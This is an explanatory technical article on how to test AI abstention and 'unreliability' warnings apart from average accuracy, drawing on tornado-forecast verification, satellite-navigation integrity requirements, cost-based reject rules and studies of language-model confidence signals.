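# Validating AI Abstention and Unreliability Warnings Separately from Average Accuracy

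## Why average accuracy does not show whether a warning works

A warning is a mark on an artificial intelligence system's output showing that nobody should rely on it. A program that reads chest X-rays may send a scan to a radiologist with the note "uncertain", and a chatbot may reply "I don't know". The chatbot's reply is an abstention, which is the strongest form of warning because it withholds the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, uses the word more broadly, for hedged answers as well as outright refusals. It also counts refusals of dangerous requests, which are a separate subject because the withheld answer may be correct.

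Many systems compute a signal for each output, such as a confidence score between 0 and 1, and add a warning when it falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 will usually produce more warnings, even though the system's answers stay the same.

Average accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. It doesn't take warnings into account, so it cannot show whether they appear on the outputs that need a warning. To check this, a tester first needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when an output is too wrong for anyone to rely on. Outputs that are too wrong under this rule count as failures, and all others count as right. For example, a medical transcript with a misplaced comma might count as right, while one with the wrong dose would count as a failure.

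### Four cells and six rates

Each output is either right or a failure, and either carries a warning or does not, which gives four possible combinations. Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each produce 1,000 outputs, get 900 of them right and warn on 150.

| | A: failures | A: right outputs | B: failures | B: right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 70 | 15 | 135 |
| No warning | 20 | 830 | 85 | 765 |
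| Total | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Six rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | unwarned outputs ÷ all outputs | 850/1,000 = 85% | 850/1,000 = 85% |
| Selective error rate | unwarned failures ÷ unwarned outputs | 20/850 = 2.4% | 85/850 = 10% |
| Silent failure rate | unwarned failures ÷ all outputs | 20/1,000 = 2% | 85/1,000 = 8.5% |
| Detection rate | warned failures ÷ all failures | 80/100 = 80% | 15/100 = 15% |
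| False alarm rate | warned right outputs ÷ all right outputs | 70/900 = 7.8% | 135/900 = 15% |
| Warning precision | warned failures ÷ all warnings | 80/150 = 53% | 15/150 = 10% |

Both systems have the same accuracy and coverage, but about one in forty of A's unmarked outputs is wrong, compared with one in ten of B's. B's error rate would be the same without any warnings.

B's warnings are no better than random flagging. Flagging 150 of the 1,000 outputs at random would, on average, catch 15% of the failures and 15% of the correct outputs, and B flags the same proportions. B's warning precision and selective error rate in the table also both equal its overall failure rate. B's users therefore lose 135 correct outputs without getting a lower error rate on the rest.

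Each of the six rates can mislead when read alone. A system that never warns has full coverage and no false alarms, and one that always warns detects every failure. The silent failure rate can also fall while the similar-looking selective error rate stays the same. If B marked half its outputs at random instead of 15%, its silent failure rate would fall from 8.5% to about 5%, but its unmarked outputs would be wrong as often as before.

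The public leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of 6,000 factual questions, includes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67% and GPT-6 Astra led on an index that deducts points for wrong answers. A model can reach 1% by declining only when it lacks the answer or by declining nearly everything, and the hallucination rate does not distinguish the two.

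Real models with nearly equal accuracy can differ as widely as A and B in what reaches the user. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, and so rewards guessing. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked models to describe people, places and works drawn at random from the database Wikidata. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that matched the subject 38.8% of the time. But Llama declined far more often, so its description was wrong in only 30% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

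Neither comparison fills all four cells, because a declined question leaves no answer to grade. These figures therefore don't show how many abstentions replaced an error. If gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered 46% of the questions correctly but declined about half of them at random, the result would be the same split of 22, 26 and 52. That is implausible for a model in o4-mini's class, but only the withheld answers could settle it. To measure a detection rate, a tester has to record what the system would have said, for instance by saving each answer before the warning step removes it.

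Wen and colleagues describe a common alternative, in which people label each question beforehand as one to answer or one to decline. This suits questions that have no answer. But for ordinary errors it scores abstention wrongly, because it penalizes a model for declining an answerable question even when the model's answer would have been wrong.

### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Accuracy can also mislead when someone computes it on the warnings themselves. The classic case is John Finley's tornado forecasting for the US Army Signal Corps, which Murphy (1996) reconstructed in detail in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May 1884, usually twice a day, Finley forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. These are the pooled results.

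| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Tornadoes were so rare that the score depended mostly on the occasions without one.

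Finley's forecasts were useful. They predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes, a detection rate of 55%, while 100 warnings issued at random would have predicted about two. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have predicted none, yet its accuracy was higher than Finley's.

The same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score that amounts to the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley's score is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. System A scores 0.72, and system B scores zero, as does any system that always warns or never warns. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) applies the same subtraction to language models, taking the abstention rate on questions a model had answered incorrectly minus the rate on questions it had answered correctly.

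Gilbert's harsher score took the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed and calculated the share that were hits, after subtracting from both counts the roughly two hits expected by chance. Finley's forecasts scored 0.216 on this measure and 0.523 on Peirce's, mostly because the two scores treat his 72 false alarms differently. Peirce's score divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely lower the result, while Gilbert's includes them in the total by which the hits are divided. Finley's false alarm rate is 2.6%, but forecasters often quote the similarly named "false alarm ratio", which CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page on forecast verification, gives as 72%. That ratio is the share of warnings that were false alarms, or one minus warning precision. When failures are rare, a system can have a tiny false alarm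 rate and still be wrong in most of its warnings.

Some of the 72 false alarms in Finley's table may have been hits. He conceded that his network of more than 800 reporting stations did not cover the districts adequately, so some tornadoes surely went unrecorded. Any test of warnings can miss events in the same way.

Gilbert's objection applies to current measures too. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) scores language models on "abstain accuracy", the share of all questions on which the model answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong. System A scores 91% on this measure and system B scores 78%. A system that gives the same answers but never warns scores 90%, one point below A, even though it gives no warning on any of the 100 failures.

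*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of models trained to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of the model Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It was able to solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if the model got at least one right answer in five attempts. The totals nearly match, but only 79% of the individual decisions were correct, and a model that never handed anything over would have scored 81.8%. These figures imply that the model handed over about 41% of the problems it could not solve, whereas handing over the same number of problems at random would have caught about 18%. Its decisions were therefore informative, as Finley's were, but far less so than the matching totals suggest.

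### Ranking, calibration and decision

A warning can fail in its ranking, its calibration or its decision. Each kind of failure needs a different fix, and a good result on one of the three is no evidence about the other two.

Confidence scores rank outputs well when failures get lower scores than correct outputs, whatever the exact values. If failures and correct outputs are thoroughly mixed along the scale, no threshold can remove errors without also discarding correct answers.

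Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are right, so that about 70% of the outputs marked 70% are right. Suppose system B marks every output 90% and picks its 150 warnings at random. Since it is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it contains no information about which 100 are wrong. Now suppose another system marks every right output 99% and every failure 98%. A threshold of 98.5% would catch every failure because the ranking is perfect, but the probabilities are badly wrong because none of the outputs marked 98% are right. A user who took that 98% at face value would trust a wrong output.

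Cases between these extremes are more typical. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones about as well as published studies report for factual questions. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstention meant discarding 52% of its right answers. The size of that loss depends on the ranking they assumed, but the simulation shows that even a well-calibrated model can lose many right answers when it abstains to avoid errors.

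The opposite also occurs, where confidence scores are poor as probabilities but still help identify errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot test in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct legal holding from a list, or abstain if the list did not contain it. When the correct holding was missing, the model still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 on those wrong picks. Yet making the model abstain whenever its confidence fell below 0.90 cut the wrong picks to about the level that a separate checking model achieved, so the ranking of answers by confidence must have held some usable information. *Chinese Decision* (2026) similarly found that the largest of three related models was the best at identifying its own errors despite having a higher calibration error.

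The decision step turns a signal into action. Someone has to choose a threshold that reflects the harm from errors and abstentions, and the system has to follow it. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and an abstention scores zero, then answering scores at least as well as abstaining, on average, only when the chance of being right is at least 90%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a threshold calculated this way is correct only if the confidence is calibrated. Otherwise, a designer has to find the threshold by trial on labelled cases, which is how *Commit or Abstain?* describes the choice of its 0.90 threshold.

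Lowering the threshold for issuing a warning can raise the detection rate without improving the underlying signal. American tornado warnings caught more tornadoes in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s, with slightly more false alarms. Glahn (2005) reports an analysis by the meteorologist Brooks, who interpreted this as a change in threshold, with forecast quality staying about the same.

Decisions can also fail when the model is left to set its own threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told language models in the prompt how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and let them answer or abstain. The models answered nearly every question, however high the penalty. When the researchers instead used the penalty and each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, all ten models scored better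 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at penalties of ten and above. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used in their decisions. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, so on that test the stated confidence was also at fault.

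## Deciding what a warning must guarantee

About one in forty of system A's unmarked outputs is wrong. That might be acceptable in a tool that recommends films, but not in one that reads out drug doses. Testing can't determine how many silent failures are acceptable, so a designer has to decide. The designer has to do this before testing begins, because anyone who waits for the results will be tempted to pick a limit that the system already meets.

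Satellite navigation is a useful model because aviation authorities specify its warnings separately from its accuracy. *Protection Level Formulations for Distance Measuring Equipment (DME)* (Weaver, Zampieri and Osechas, 2023) traces this practice to the first evaluations of GPS for civil aviation. Aircraft already navigated using ground stations, which had monitors that could shut down a faulty station within seconds. GPS on its own had no such monitor, so engineers began to specify "integrity", meaning how far a user can trust the position, including whether a warning comes in time when the position is unsafe to use.

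### The figures for one type of landing approach

EGNOS is a European system of ground stations and satellites that corrects GPS positions and warns aircraft when not to use those positions. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists what the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires for each phase of flight. These are the figures for APV-I, an approach in which satellite signals guide the aircraft vertically as well as sideways.

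| Property | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The error that 95% of positions must stay within | 16 m horizontally, 20 m vertically |
| Alert limit | The largest error that is safe to use without a warning | 40 m horizontally, 50 m vertically |
| Integrity risk | The probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | The longest allowed delay between the start of the excessive error and the warning | 10 seconds |
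| Continuity | The probability that a service available at the start runs without an unexpected interruption | Interruption risk of 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Availability | The share of time in which the system is usable | 99% to 99.999% |

The accuracy requirement sets no limit on the error in 5% of positions, so a system could meet it while placing one aircraft in a hundred half a kilometre from its true position without a warning. The integrity requirement rules this out. Since a receiver cannot measure its own error, it computes a cautious upper bound called the protection level. The system counts as unavailable whenever this bound exceeds the alert limit.

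The requirements allow far more interruptions than silent failures. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, put the length of a precision approach at 150 seconds. Over that time, the continuity figure allows about 8 interruptions in 100,000 approaches, which is 400 times the integrity risk. A crew can break off the approach and try again when it loses guidance, but it doesn't know to do so when the system gives a wrong position without a warning.

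EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but not the one for continuity. Even in the core of its service area, the European Union commits only to an interruption risk below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, about 12 times what ICAO specifies. ICAO still lets authorities publish approaches that use the system if they deal with the extra interruptions, for example by forbidding flight plans that rely on satellite navigation alone. In October 2023, solar activity and a geomagnetic storm made the service unavailable for limited periods in parts of Europe, but the operators detected no case of an excessive error without a timely alert. A few days cannot confirm an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million, but on those days the system failed as intended, by withdrawing the service.

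### Translating the requirements for an AI system

An alert limit works for a position estimate because the error is a distance. Errors in text have no such scale, so a designer has to list the kinds that count as failures. If a system answers questions about insurance policies, a wrong payout limit is clearly a failure and an awkward sentence isn't. A correct answer that leaves out an important exclusion is harder to classify, and unless the list covers it, graders may classify it differently.

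The tolerated failure rate needs a unit. ICAO allows an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million per approach, but 1 in 10 million per hour for flight between airports. Since 24 approaches of 150 seconds fit into an hour, the approach limit allows about 48 times as much risk per hour. Similarly, a small risk per answer can add up to a large risk per task. If someone writes a report using 20 of system A's unmarked answers, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 38%, assuming the errors are independent.

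Software that processes 30 camera images a second and fails on one in a million would fail about every nine hours if the failures were independent. In practice, if it misses a person in one image, it will probably miss them in the next few too, so it makes more sense to count each run of misses as one failure and set the limit per hour of operation.

Failures that affect many users at once may need a stricter limit. Weaver and colleagues cite a limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour for the navigation system of an individual aircraft, but 1 in 10 million for satellite navigation, because one faulty signal can mislead many aircraft. A bad update to a widely used AI model can likewise give thousands of people the same wrong answer on the same day. An average failure rate doesn't distinguish these errors from the same number spread over a year.

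Time to alert runs from the start of the error until the user receives the warning. EGNOS divides a six-second limit into 5.2 seconds for the system and 0.8 for the user's display, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*. A chatbot that streams its answer and checks it only at the end may warn the user after they have copied it into an email. If a person has to take over after the warning, the designer must also leave time for them to understand the situation.

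How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one and who has to deal with it. If specialists can check 80 of the 400 questions that arrive each day, the system can warn on at most 20% of them, counting both false alarms and real failures. A requirement also needs a minimum coverage, the share of questions answered without a warning, to rule out a system that warns on everything.

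### Silent failure rate or selective error rate

The silent failure rate corresponds to integrity risk. Weaver and colleagues define a loss of integrity as a failure without a timely alert, and its probability is measured over all cases, including those with a warning. The selective error rate covers only the cases without a warning, so it equals the silent failure rate divided by coverage. System A leaves most of its outputs unmarked, so its selective error rate (2.4%) is close to its silent failure rate (2%). A system that answered only 10% of questions and got a fifth of those answers wrong would also have a silent failure rate of 2%, but its selective error rate would be 20%.

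A limit on the silent failure rate suits someone who is responsible for a known number of cases and wants to cap the total harm. If a hospital sends 50,000 scans a year through a system with a limit of 0.1%, it can expect at most 50 silent failures a year, whatever the coverage. A limit on the selective error rate suits someone who receives an unmarked answer and has to decide whether to rely on it, because it doesn't help them that the system declined many other questions.

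The silent failure rate can be misleading if users retry after an abstention. Suppose they rephrase a declined question until they get an unmarked answer, and each attempt behaves like a new case. Every user eventually gets an unmarked answer, so the share of users who get a wrong one equals the selective error rate. For the system that answers only 10% of questions, that share is 20%, ten times the silent failure rate per attempt. If users are likely to keep trying, the designer should limit the selective error rate or count silent failures per task.

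### What follows a warning

Withholding the output works well when the user can wait or look elsewhere, but the user loses any correct answers that the system withholds by mistake. Marking the output keeps those answers available, and makes sense if the user can check them, for instance against a linked passage. However, a marked failure counts as caught in both error rates even if the user ignores the mark, so a designer who chooses marking needs separate evidence that users act on it.

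Handing the case to a person takes staff and time, and it helps only if that person has knowledge or information the system lacked. Some systems need an automatic fallback because having no output is dangerous. A moving vehicle, for example, still has to steer or brake when its camera software becomes unreliable. The fallback should not be vulnerable to whatever caused the original failure. Weaver and colleagues study ground stations as a backup for satellite navigation because aircraft can use them when satellite signals are unavailable. A second language model trained on much the same text is a weaker backup because it may repeat the first model's mistakes.

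### Two complete requirements

The following figures are invented, but they show how much a designer must decide before a test can give a clear pass or fail.

| | Questions about insurance policies | Forklift that detects people by camera |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An answer gives a wrong amount, date or party, or omits an exclusion that would change it | The software misses a person within 10 m of the forklift's path, or places them more than 0.5 m from their true position |
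| Tolerated silent failures | At most 1% of unmarked answers | At most 1 episode per 100,000 operating hours, and 1 per 10 million from faults that could affect the whole fleet |
| Timing of the warning | Before any part of the answer appears | Within 0.3 seconds of the start of the error |
| False alarms | At most 10% of right answers | At most 1 false stop per 8 operating hours |
| Coverage or availability | At least 80% of questions get an unmarked answer | Usable for at least 98% of scheduled hours |
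| Response | Withhold the answer, show the relevant passages and send the question to a specialist, who replies within two hours | Stop the forklift, using a laser scanner and brakes that work without the camera software; an operator restarts it |

The insurance requirement limits the selective error rate because employees rely on each unmarked answer. At 400 questions a day, this limit still allows up to four wrong answers a day without a warning. If the insurer thinks that is too many, it should lower the limit before the test. Under this requirement, system A passes on coverage (85%) and false alarms (7.8%) but fails on selective error rate (2.4%). System B has the same coverage but fails on both false alarms and selective error rate.

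The forklift requirement limits silent failures per hour because people nearby are at risk whenever the machine is moving. At the permitted rate, fifty forklifts each running 4,000 hours a year would have two silent failures a year in total. A forklift moving at 2 metres a second travels 0.6 m before the latest permitted warning, so the stopping distance has to allow for that. The stricter limit is 1 in 10 million hours, which the whole fleet would take 50 years to run, so counting failures would take too long to verify it.

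### Deriving a threshold from costs

If a designer can assign numerical weights to errors and abstentions, a short calculation gives the threshold. Chow (1957) treated the machine recognition of characters as a problem of risk, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. The general rule, usually named after him, dates to his 1970 paper. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) starts from that paper.

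Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

p − (1 − p)L > 0

p(1 + L) > L

p > L/(1 + L)

With L = 3, the system should answer only when p exceeds 75%. With L = 9, the threshold is 90%. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 when L = 3, so the system should give it. When L = 9, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the system should withhold it.

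Research papers often write the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for an abstention, which gives a threshold of 1 − c. The two versions match when c = 1/(1 + L). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, which corresponds to L = 4 and a threshold of 80%. It points out that the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so for this purpose a signal only has to show whether an answer is above or below the threshold.

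Answers exactly at the threshold include L right ones for every wrong one. A designer who sets L at 9 is therefore willing to withhold nine right answers to stop one error, and should accept a warning precision as low as 10% in borderline cases.

The same scoring can show whether a set of warnings is better than none. If each system withholds every output it warns about, then over 1,000 cases system A scores 830 − 20L and system B scores 765 − 85L. Without warnings, either system would score 900 − 100L.

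| | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 770 | 650 |
| System B | 510 | 0 |
| Either system without warnings | 600 | 0 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 |

A's warnings improve the score whenever L is above 0.875. B's improve it only when L is above 9, but B's total is then negative, so abstaining on everything would be better. B's warnings therefore never beat both answering everything and abstaining on everything, whatever the value of L.

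### Where the cost rule fails

The rule depends on p being correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each output class. The costs can cause problems even when the probabilities are correct.

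Using a single L treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose two answers about a prescription each have a 95% chance of being right. If the first is wrong, the patient gets the wrong collection date and the system loses 2 points. If the second is wrong, the patient gets ten times the intended dose and the system loses 500. The expected scores are 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 and 0.95 − 0.05 × 500 = −24.05, so the system should give the first answer and withhold the second, although its confidence in both is the same. The general form of the rule in Franc and colleagues accounts for this by comparing the penalty for abstaining with the expected loss, which weights each possible error by its probability and its penalty. That requires a probability for each kind of error, which a single confidence score doesn't provide.

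The harm from a wrong answer also differs between users. A wrong answer about a dose does little harm if a pharmacist checks it, but could do serious harm if a patient acts on it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with an abstention cost that varies from case to case, so the threshold varies too. This works only if the system knows who is asking and what is at stake. Otherwise, the supplier can set the threshold for the users who could be harmed most, or provide the confidence score and let each customer choose a threshold. Stating the penalty in the prompt is not a dependable substitute, because it changed the models' behaviour very little in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

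The costs are often unknown or hard to compare, such as an injury against an hour of a specialist's time. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives that don't require a cost for abstention. A designer can cap the selective error rate and answer as many cases as possible within that cap, or fix the coverage and minimise the selective error rate. They prove that the best policy in both cases has the same form as under Chow's rule: answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes a related approach and limits abstention rates directly.

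A cap on errors implies a value for L, which the designer can work out afterwards. The insurer's 1% cap applies to the average over all unmarked answers, so the system can give some riskier answers if others are very safe. If the riskiest answer it gives under the cap has a 90% chance of being right, the insurer has in effect set L at 9. The insurer should then raise the cap if it would not give up nine right answers to prevent one error, and lower it if it would give up more than nine.

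## Choosing the signal that triggers the warning

The cost rule compares a threshold with p, the probability that an answer is right. No system can measure p directly, so a designer has to choose a signal as a proxy. Signals differ in cost and in the model access they require, and each one misses certain kinds of error.

### Probabilities from the model's output

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class it was trained on, and these probabilities add up to 100%. The simplest confidence signal is the highest of these probabilities, which requires no extra computation. But a classifier trained only on cars, trucks and bicycles has to divide the 100% among those three classes even when the picture shows a dog, so it can give one of them a high probability when all three are wrong.

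A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. Suppose the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their product, 0.22, is the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so an answer of 40 tokens at 0.95 each gets only 0.13. Many designers therefore average the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives a typical probability per token of 0.68 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one. But averaging can hide a single doubtful token, which may be the year or the dose. Using the lowest token probability, 0.3 in the short answer, avoids this problem.

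All three versions mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording, a problem that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean Paris, but split it between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". *SAGE* (2026) adds that token-level doubt is often a poor guide in reasoning problems, where being right depends on the whole response. Some providers and models also don't expose token probabilities, and *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, has a setting that greys them out.

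### Asking the model about its own answer

To compute P(True), a designer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True" or "Yes". This takes one short extra query. Yang and colleagues trace the method to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and others, which distinguished it from P(IK), a prediction of whether the model knows the answer, made before it has given one. The extra query doesn't always give a better signal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking could beat the average log-probability of an answer but not the total.

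Verbal confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with any chatbot, but the result can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels such as "MOSTLY_GUESSING", and a choice between answering and passing. If all three measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, but the correlations between the three pairs of measures were 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07.

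Nearly nine in ten of the numerical confidence ratings were 90 or higher. In the third format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering gives the better expected score whenever confidence exceeds 67%. Yet the models declined to answer 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. A designer who uses verbal confidence should therefore test the exact prompt that the product will use, and test again if the wording changes.

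### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers. A designer can sample several answers and treat disagreement as a sign of error. The simplest measure of agreement, self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings spread. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it the next year. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out the procedure. A second, smaller model compares the samples in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each one implies the other. If p(c) is the share of samples in cluster c, the semantic entropy is

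H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose ten samples answer the question of when a bridge opened. Six give 1932 in various wordings, three give 1933 and one gives 1934.

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)

H = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

H would be 0 if all ten answers had agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all had differed. The clustering step can mistake a difference in detail for a disagreement. "March 1932" implies "1932" but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test may put them in separate clusters.

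This version needs only the text of the answers, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and checking them against each other takes up to 45 pairwise comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a classifier that uses less compute by predicting semantic entropy from a single pass through the model.

### Classifiers trained on activations

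As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right. To build one, a designer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations and trains the probe on them. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation per answer, but it requires access to the model's internals.

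In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the best probes trained on labelled answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than measures of how unusual the activations were, which need no labels. The paper tested both on three small, older models using failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best trained probes scored 0.76 to 0.89, while the label-free measures scored 0.51 to 0.62.

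A probe may simply learn which topics are difficult. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with probes that used a model's activations before it answered to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. They compared these probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. On factual questions, the classifier did as well as or better than the probe in nine of eleven cases when each probe used the earliest layer at which it worked. When each probe used the best of 21 layers, it scored higher than the classifier in all eleven cases, by 0.04 to 0.13, but choosing the best layer on the same questions inflates the probe's score. Designers should run the same comparison before concluding that a probe detects errors.

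### Errors that repeat in every sample

If a model has learned a false fact, it may give the same wrong answer every time, which makes semantic entropy zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). For each question a model answered wrongly, they generated 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent if every one meant the same as the original. They tested several signals on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions. The ranges below are failure AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and question set.

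| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set for training and testing | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, different question sets | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied and the worst at detecting errors that repeated. It can score below chance on repeated errors because they have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little and so look less reliable. This failure follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors, so it is less informative than the fact that every other signal also got worse on repeated errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests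 that token probability could in principle catch a repeated error, but in these tests it did little better than chance.

Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as size increased, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues as models improve, checks based on agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

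### Separate verifiers and retrieval checks

A second model may not share the first one's errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error on a question, Llama3.1-70B also made that error consistently in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer into a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when training and testing used the same question set.

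A larger second model helped more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825 on repeated errors. Adding a Llama verifier raised the score to 0.845 with 3 billion parameters and to 0.879 with 70 billion. A designer who can run the 70-billion model on every answer should also consider using it to answer the questions.

A retrieval check searches a collection of documents and tests whether what it finds supports the answer. It can catch an error that every model shares, but it fails if the documents are wrong or don't cover the question. For example, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, searched Wikipedia for 1,000 SimpleQA questions and found nothing usable for 320 of them.

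### Whether models act on their own confidence

A designer can let the model say "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold to one of these signals. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence drives its decision to abstain, using the same 1,000 questions rewritten with four options each. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B, and all four answered without reasoning first.

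In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match observed accuracy. They call the result calibrated confidence. They also showed each model its answer and asked for a verbal rating on a ten-step scale.

The second phase added the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained more often when its calibrated confidence from the first phase was lower, and about half the time when it was 77%. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did.

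However, GPT-4o's abstentions were not very useful. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second phase it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. If its other answers stayed mostly the same, abstaining removed about 337 right answers and about 229 wrong ones. Its detection rate was then about 63% and its false alarm rate about 53%, which gives a Peirce score of 0.10, compared with 0.72 for system A. The instructions may have contributed by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

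In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. They averaged the activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to the activations while the model answered 500 new questions. At the strongest setting for high confidence, Gemma abstained on 7.0% of questions. When the researchers subtracted the difference instead, it abstained on 66.5%.

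They attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of confidence in this phase was the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. This measure includes the tendency to abstain, so it is partly linked to abstention by definition. The experiment shows that activations control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that a separate sense of confidence controls it.

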